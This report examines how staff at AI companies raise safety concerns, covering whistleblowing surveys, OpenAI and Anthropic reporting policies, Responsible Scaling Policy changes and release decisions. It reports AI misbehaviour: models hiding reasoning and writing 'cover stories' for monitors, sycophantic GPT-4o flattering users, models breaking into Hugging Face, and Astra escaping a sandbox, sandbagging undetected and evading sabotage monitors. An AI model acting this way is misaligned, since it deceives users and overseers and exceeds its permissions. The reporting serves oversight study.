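
Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model and just before its planned deployment, when a serious change would delay the launch. The ethics staff interviewed had better experiences when they joined at the design stage. A few worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval, and they usually liked this. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

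Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. One recommendation from these discussions was to let people at several levels of an organisation veto a project. This goes further than OpenAI's current process, in which the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. However, the participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and they had less reason than a product manager to worry about vetoes stopping sound projects.

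Staff also had to be able to cope with the consequences of speaking up. Respondents in Widder and colleagues' study mentioned debts, children and medical conditions as reasons to keep quiet. One interviewee found it easier to act because he had inherited life insurance money and no longer needed his salary. Another said that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay in the United States to a job, often have very little time to find a new job before they must leave. A well-paid AI researcher on such a visa may therefore be unable to risk dismissal, even with enough savings to live on.

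One interviewee who had started his company's AI ethics work realised that if a serious problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to become a whistleblower. He saw no protection for himself, so he resigned before that happened. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that women and members of minorities often faced more of this pressure.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees agreed that regulation would make leaders take their work more seriously, especially if it carried fines. They also wanted it because a legal standard could settle what score a model had to reach on a fairness test. Engineers asked this when interviewees recommended a test, and often nobody had an answer. But some interviewees feared that a single rule for every product could do harm, for example by requiring all platforms to collect data on users' ethnicity or gender.

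### Do engineers lack awareness or power?

*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. If this lack of awareness is the main problem, training and codes of conduct should help.

A newer study suggests that engineers lack the power to act on the ethical risks they see. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes Alessia Vlasceanu's interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and knew of safeguards they wanted to add. But they worked to tight deadlines, and their employers rewarded speed over rigour. Vlasceanu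 calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and doubts that more training for individual engineers would solve the problem.

The two findings may be compatible. An engineer who can list a system's risks when an interviewer asks may not think of them during an ordinary working day. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so they could hardly have found a lack of awareness. A company would probably need both to prompt engineers to look for risks and to give them time to act on what they find.

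The university's announcement does not say how many engineers Vlasceanu interviewed, and she plans a larger survey to test the findings. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo surveyed 421 software developers in 2024. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, and that most said they would turn a blind eye if work put them in a compromising position. Regret is therefore common even among developers who were not recruited for having a complaint. But the survey covered software developers in general, and few of them can have worked on a model that might help someone build a weapon.

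### Surveys inside the leading AI companies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that helps staff at AI companies who are thinking of reporting a danger. Its founder, Karl Koch, discussed its interviews and an earlier survey of insiders in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast's host has donated to the group. Most insiders surveyed did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. None was confident that a regulator would understand a report and act on it. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

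Koch said that the vast majority of people his team spoke to would raise a concern inside the company first. If so, the internal channel matters most, but many staff don't know whether they have one. A policy against retaliation can reassure only people who know about it. Protection from retaliation also would not remove another obstacle, doubt about what counts as a serious concern. AIWI tries to address that doubt with a service that connects staff anonymously with independent experts, without requiring them to reveal confidential information.

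These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of respondents. If only 20 people answered and none trusted regulators, the share of all staff who distrust them could be as low as 86%, even if AIWI had chosen the 20 at random. With volunteers who already know about a whistleblowing group, the true share could be even lower.

AIWI has since developed a new survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey is open to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. Its questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops staff from raising them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff use. AIWI has said it will publish a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

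AIWI also has to exclude impostors without identifying respondents. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so the survey includes questions about details that only an insider would know. AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and this contradiction may put off the most cautious employees. AIWI will not compare companies, so even if many people respond, the survey will not show whether staff find it easier to object at Anthropic or at OpenAI.

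### What staff at the leading companies said in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July made more staff willing to talk to journalists, or led more journalists to ask them. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) linked it to a broader shift in how AI companies thought about building larger models safely, and described real concern among researchers. Huo's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), for the US broadcaster NPR, reported that researchers thought the leading companies were too focused on racing each other.

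Later that September, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonies from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Palisade gave Reuters exclusive access, and The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report under the title *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The speakers said AI companies celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, compared the companies to blindfolded racers.

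The social learning account implies that celebrating builders in this way would teach staff to put speed first. The testimonies also match older complaints about reorganisations. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, described constant restructuring at some of the companies. She said that before she left in 2024, OpenAI was becoming more divided into separate groups and staff were finding it harder to influence the technology's direction.

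Unlike most participants in the academic studies, these speakers used their names, and some still worked for the companies they were criticising. The risk to their careers makes their statements more credible. Their openness may also mean that their employers tolerate some public criticism, although a company can more easily tolerate a general warning about the industry than an objection to its next release.

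*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profits over safety.

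Mills's sources also said that some advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This is a new version of the old measurement problem, because an evaluator who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers cannot easily cite a test score as proof when the score itself is in doubt.

The people Mills interviewed described open arguments at work about whether to release models or even train them, but doubted that these would change what executives did. Safer reporting channels would do little about that. Changing executives' decisions would take someone with the power to stop a release, or a penalty that makes stopping more attractive to them.

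### How the companies replied

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is a fair answer to staff who see internal deployment as the cautious option.

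Neither reply directly addressed the complaint about executives. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the Axios report contained no response from executives to the fear that they would put profits first.

In public, the chief executives sound worried too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. So they may disagree with staff less about whether the danger exists than about how much to give up because of it. Reuters reported that both companies launched new models that same month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one.

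Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in Palisade's project, thinks AI companies exaggerate how much of the problem is purely coordination. In his view, a company doing something very dangerous should just slow down. This challenges the conclusion of the earlier two-company game, in which a company that delays alone loses out to its rival. His argument is strongest if the company itself would suffer from a disaster or is far enough ahead to delay without being overtaken, and weaker if the company expects a less careful rival to take its place.

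### Whose views are missing

None of these sources shows what share of staff at a leading AI company has an unresolved concern. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work at OpenAI and Anthropic and that 24 of them spoke to Mills. If one worried employee in 20 is willing to talk to a journalist, about 480 employees (5%) are worried, but if only one in 200 is willing, 4,800 (48%) are, and Mills's article could be the same in either case. Some of Mills's sources also worked outside the companies, and readers cannot tell how many, or how close any of the sources was to a release decision.

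Palisade sought testimony from people who were worried about AI, so the videos cannot show how common their view is. Widder and colleagues say their survey cannot show how widespread a concern is either. Satisfied staff have little reason to answer such a survey or call a reporter, so these sources, like the public record of releases, probably miss many concerns that led to changes.

But fear also keeps people with serious complaints out of these studies. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. Rakova and colleagues noticed that some of their interviewees had left their organisations within about a year, and a survey of current employees only would miss people like them.

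The accounts are more reliable about how concerns fail than about how often they fail. Interviewees in several studies, at different companies and in different years, independently described launch deadlines and missing measures as obstacles, and they are unlikely to have all misread their workplaces in the same way. But nearly all of them described decisions that went against them, and a manager who overruled an engineer might have had good reasons that the engineer never heard.

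AI companies could find out much more by letting an outside body survey their entire staff and publish the response rate. The nuclear industry has done something similar with a survey of workers at almost every US site. The most useful questions would be about events rather than opinions, such as whether someone had kept a concern about a release to themselves in the past year, or had raised one and never got an answer.

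## What company codes and reporting policies commit staff to

Most insiders in AIWI's early survey did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one, so outsiders can at least check how employees should raise concerns and what the company promises in return.

The duties on staff are light. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) expects staff to report misconduct but only asks them to raise a safety concern, and only when ordinary discussion has not dealt with it. An engineer who stays silent about a dangerous model has therefore not clearly broken the policy. It expects more of managers, who should take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly.

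### A flawed test at OpenAI, ten days before a release

Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI learns that colleagues measured a model's ability to help with biological weapons by letting it try each task once. A real attacker could try many times and keep the best answer. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The release is ten days away, and the evaluator's manager does not want to repeat the test.

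The flaw in this invented scenario is realistic. Anthropic (2026) records in a log of changes to its safety framework that some of its 2024 evaluations did not use basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

At OpenAI, the evaluator's next step depends on why the colleagues cut the test short. A deliberate breach of the company's AI safety rules counts as misconduct, while an honest mistake or questionable judgement counts as an "AI safety concern", a category that also includes failures to comply with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI handles the two kinds of report very differently, even though the evaluator may not know the colleagues' reasons.

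If the evaluator alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The evaluator should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. With ten days left before the release, that update could come almost three weeks after it.

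OpenAI prefers to discuss safety concerns through normal channels, because judging them can take a lot of context. An evaluator whose concern isn't resolved that way can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour service for anonymous reports that the company launched in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance then consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can decide that they are, or take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review ends but sets no deadline.

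The review checks whether the right people have enough information, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe, but still useful. The NASA officials who approved the Challenger launch never learned that engineers had objected, and a review of this kind could have brought the objections to their attention. In the example, Compliance could tell the Safety Advisory Group about the single-attempt test, and the group could ask for a new one. But if Compliance finds that the decision-makers already know about the flaw and accept it, the review is complete and the release goes ahead, with no appeal set out in the policy.

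OpenAI also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable for most decisions, since a company cannot reopen every one that somebody dislikes. But in Vaughan's account of the years before Challenger, people who were gradually accepting more damage could sincerely have said that their own decisions met these criteria.

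OpenAI's written policy gives broad protection against retaliation. It covers subtle treatment such as isolating someone, and a reporter needs only a reasonable belief that a concern deserves more attention. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an evaluator who gets a bad review after objecting may struggle to show that the objection was the reason. For some kinds of report, the company may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. The examples it gives are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace, and they do not include AI safety.

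### The same flaw at Anthropic

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the company handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. To report the single-attempt test under the published policy, an evaluator at Anthropic would need to connect it to a commitment in the RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but does not say how many attempts a test must allow. A colleague could argue that the effort was significant even though the test was imperfect.

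Since February 2026, staff have been able to ask informally about a possible breach before reporting it. This could help the many insiders who doubt they would recognise a serious concern. But the RSP's promise to investigate applies to reports, so an evaluator who only asks a question is not guaranteed an investigation.

Staff can send a formal report, anonymously if they choose, to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or another designated recipient. At least one of the designated recipients is an executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms and document its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, confirmed or not, and prompt notice of any confirmed report that involves a material safety risk. If the investigation is still open on release day, the board might not hear of the concern until the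 next quarterly update.

The RSO also approves relevant releases and interprets the RSP, so the person who receives a complaint may have approved the decision it concerns. When AIWI reviewed the policy in December 2025, reports about the RSO's behaviour went to Anthropic's president. Version 3.4 requires such reports to go to at least one board member. This is an improvement, but it may not cover a complaint about a test the RSO relied on, because such a complaint is not necessarily about the RSO.

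| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding with enough information? | Did the company fail to follow the RSP? |
| Where to report | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, Integrity Line and others | Normal discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | RSO or another designated recipient |
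| Timing | Aim of 2 business days to acknowledge and 30 days to update | No deadline | "Promptly" |
| Role of the board | Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | Safety and Security Committee may hear of the concern | Quarterly updates on all reports |

Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's RSP delays a release while someone investigates a report. An evaluator with ten days left before a release still has to persuade someone with the authority to postpone it.

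### Concerns that fall outside the policies

OpenAI's policy covers almost any subject apart from purely personal disputes. It mainly restricts whom staff may tell. They can go to a public authority without warning the company. But OpenAI treats leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, and it forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. In the European Union, the law may protect a public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example if it concerns an imminent danger to the public.

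At Anthropic the main restriction is on what a report can be about. GovAI noted that version 3.0 of the RSP removed, without explanation, any mention of cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. The capability thresholds in version 3.4 concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. An employee who thinks a model is too good at breaking into computer networks might therefore find no threshold to cite, in a year when such break-ins were among the industry's most serious incidents. The employee could still use Anthropic's other channels, but the rules for those aren't public.

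Outsiders cannot tell how Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would handle the evaluator's concern. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a table of how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems, all three had disclosed that they had a policy but had not published it as of June 2026.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause

A channel for reporting breaches is only as useful as the rules that a company can breach. Anthropic's became looser in February 2026.

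Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If a model's capabilities crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to pause unless it had a matching set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place. Version 3.0 removed this language and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

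The old commitment always had an exception. As GovAI explains, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened the exception to include cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding.

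Anthropic argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the rewrite, that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

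Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

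A less obvious reason for the rewrite was the pressure on the people who judge the tests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes this pressure in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). If staff had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old RSP would have required a pause that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short of the thresholds. He does not think staff made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any.

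The thresholds left considerable room for judgement. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. In the same notice, it admitted that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

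Karnofsky's point is persuasive but incomplete. Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its stress test when the result was unwelcome, and an AI company could do the same. But removing the consequence also means the finding can achieve much less. An evaluator who showed that a model had crossed a threshold had a strong case for delay under the old rule, but now has a strong case only for frank disclosure in the next Risk Report.

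### The case against the change

GovAI's main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a well-known promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic would attract less attention by publishing a Risk Report in which it called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead. A costly pause would also have been a credible warning to others, as signalling theory suggests.

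GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. It suggested commitments that Anthropic could have kept regardless of what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits justifies one small step after another. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA.

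The GovAI researchers reacted negatively at first but later took a more positive view. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought an honest account of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. Karnofsky goes further and does not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

The disagreement is partly about what rivals would do. In the earlier two-company game, both companies would be better off if both delayed, so an agreement could help them. Karnofsky rejects that assumption because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If a rival would rather have both companies release than both delay, an agreement to delay wouldn't benefit both, and a company that pauses alone only falls behind.

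He wrote that in February 2026. By November, Anthropic and several other leading companies had signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The agreement weakens the claim that coordination is out of reach, though it doesn't prove that all of them would accept a costly delay.

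### What version 3.4 still requires

Anthropic makes some commitments regardless of what its rivals do. It will keep at least its current protections against the misuse of models for known chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous answers. It will also publish Risk Reports and have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy, though that check does not cover whether its decisions were good.

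Other commitments depend on competitors. Two of them could require a delay, and both apply only to a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research could plausibly have helped to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
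- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

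None of these terms requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to release is strongest, so Anthropic has mostly promised restraint where it would lose the least by waiting. The commitment also takes effect only with clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

Version 3.1 of the RSP made explicit that Anthropic can still choose to stop. In late November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News reported that chief executive Dario Amodei called the training delay a proactive step rather than a response to a security or safety risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable",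 but argued for slowing down. Nobody could have predicted the November decision from the text of the RSP, because it leaves the choice to the company.

### Whether a framework changes what staff do

Karnofsky gives the most detailed inside account of how a framework works in practice. Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required strong protection against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer forbidden questions about subjects such as biological weapons. This took many teams with different managers and priorities. Some built the filters into products, while others handled customer complaints about blocked requests. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP, which made clear to everyone that leadership wanted it. The Responsible Scaling Officer also met regularly with the departments involved.

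By contrast, Karnofsky found that the requirements for future models produced little focused work because nobody saw a realistic way to meet them. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when chasing a personal best than a world record. He expects a missed goal to embarrass the company and hurt the team's performance reviews. The goals would then affect rewards, which the research on ethical infrastructure suggests staff pay attention to.

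The early record is encouraging but hard to judge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The company reported completing it in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and meeting it did not require anyone to hold back a model. Karnofsky also designed the system he is defending.

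Anthropic has sometimes changed rules that were difficult to follow. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline. In the next version of its policy, it extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the security standard had to address. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the relevant risk. Both explanations are public and plausible, but an employee who relies on a rule can find that the company has changed it by the time the employee needs it.

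Version 3.4 also reduced what some staff can see. Anthropic used to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them a version with minimal redactions and gives the complete one to at least 200 employees. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons. The RSP relies partly on the employees who get the complete report to object if the public version hides too much.

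### How outsiders score the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses how much AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

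Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies could make large improvements by adopting practices already in use, since one that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest for governance, at 20% against 75%. Governance covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

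The governance scores also show that the frameworks provide for little independent challenge. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Under such a framework, an employee who objects to a release would find it hard to prove that the company had broken a promise.

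The percentages depend on the researchers' criteria, which come from the risk management framework of Campos, Papadatos and colleagues. Campos and Papadatos also worked on the scoring, and another group might weight the criteria differently. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The study predates version 3.0 of the RSP, which removed the pause commitment but added Risk Reports, so Anthropic's score could now be higher or lower.

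The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored whistleblowing policies at eight companies in 2025. It rated 29 items from 0 to 10, grouped them into five categories and weighted the categories equally.

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
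| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Protection for AI safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0.5 or less. The order of the top three means little because it depends on how the items are weighted. If all 29 items counted equally, OpenAI would lead with 5.2, followed by Google with 5.1 and Anthropic with 5.0.

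The leading companies promised to let people report concerns and to protect those who did, but said little about what would happen to the reports. None offered an appeal, and none scored above zero for measuring how well its system worked. This is a weakness because making reporting safer achieves little if the recipient does not act, as the prosecutors in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment showed.

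Some of the scores are out of date. Every company scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, but OpenAI now aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. OpenAI also scored zero for protecting staff who report that the company deceived outside evaluators or suppressed safety results, and its January 2026 examples of safety concerns still do not mention either.

Assessors can also disagree widely about the same company. Google came first in the Future of Life Institute's scores, but AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. The comparison groups differed, and a policy that looks good among AI companies can look poor among Dutch banks and manufacturers.

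### Missing evidence on outcomes

A published policy can show what a company has promised, what it left out and when it changed those promises, but not whether staff trust the reporting channel or what happened to those who used it. One insider told AIWI that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels. A former insider said that managers were automatically notified when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. Such notifications would not appear in a published policy, and they could deter staff from even finding out how to report.

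The safety of internal channels matters because most people try them first. AIWI cites figures from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme, in which 75% of people with successful cases had reported internally first, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. Comparing these figures gives only a rough idea of the risk, because they describe different groups and because employers can't easily punish someone they don't know has reported. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the others.

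AIWI asks companies to publish the number of reports they receive, how they resolved them, how many people complained of retaliation and how many reporters later left. As of June 2026, none of the six companies in its table did so. By comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

Anthropic is probably the best placed to start. It already promises its board quarterly updates on reports and, according to AIWI, has informally shared some information with METR about the use of its system. AIWI's table also needs updating, since in June it still listed Anthropic's policy as unpublished, six months after AIWI announced its publication.

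Counts of reports and retaliation would not be enough to show whether a reporting channel is safe. If a company received ten safety reports in a year and none of the reporters suffered retaliation, the true risk of retaliation could still be as high as 26%. A low number of reports would be as ambiguous as it is on other industries' hotlines, so companies would also need to survey their staff.

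## Case reports of release decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have described four decisions in enough detail to compare what staff knew, who objected and what the rules required. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model update and withdrew it within days. In August and September 2026 it delayed one model and held back another, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies or from journalists quoting them.

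### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week that spring, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

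According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Such scores teach a model which answers to favor. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which looked helpful alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, automated tests of the finished version mostly looked good, as did an A/B test that measured how a small number of users liked the update. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

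OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, which it calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but this was a weak objection because they had not identified the danger. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

They could cite little in the written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company tested for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress.

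OpenAI launched the model on the basis of good metrics, despite a few people's unfavorable impressions. It doesn't say who made that decision. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI says the launch was a mistake, but that is easier to see afterwards. Testers' unease is useful only if they feel it more often about bad updates than about good ones. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those and 18 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of the 26 updates that made them uneasy, or 31%, would be bad. A company that held back all 26 would delay more than two good updates for each bad one. That could still be worthwhile, since delaying a personality update by a week does little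 harm and gives staff time to find out what is bothering them. OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

The company promised to change its launch reviews so that deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It would also add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In the earlier model of one person's choice to object, these changes would raise p, the chance that an objection changes the decision.

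### Less time to test

In April 2025, journalists reported that the time for safety testing at OpenAI had fallen from months to days. OpenAI argued for faster testing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month. The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It said it had built a growing set of automated tests, and that experts still did slower "deep dives" to check that these tests measured the right things.

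This is a reasonable answer to part of the complaint, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight and a few days of testing today may cover more than a few weeks did before. But automated tests can find only what somebody thought to look for. The GPT-4o update did well on them, while hands-on testers, whose work is the hardest to speed up, sensed a problem. OpenAI doesn't say how long those testers had, so outsiders can't tell whether another week would have let them identify it.

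### GPT-6 Astra: delayed for weeks, then released

In July 2026, while OpenAI was preparing its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without being told to target it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, those models were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

Astra was not involved in this, but OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for future versions of the model for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under stricter rules.

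Astra's test results then became a reason for delay. In August the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model in cybersecurity, and further tests confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, staff built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

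Besides these experts, OpenAI used internal and external red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had also voluntarily told the Trump administration about the delay.

OpenAI has not named anyone who opposed the release. The main published worry was about Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, which staff and automated monitors read for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, the day of the release, states that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without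 being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

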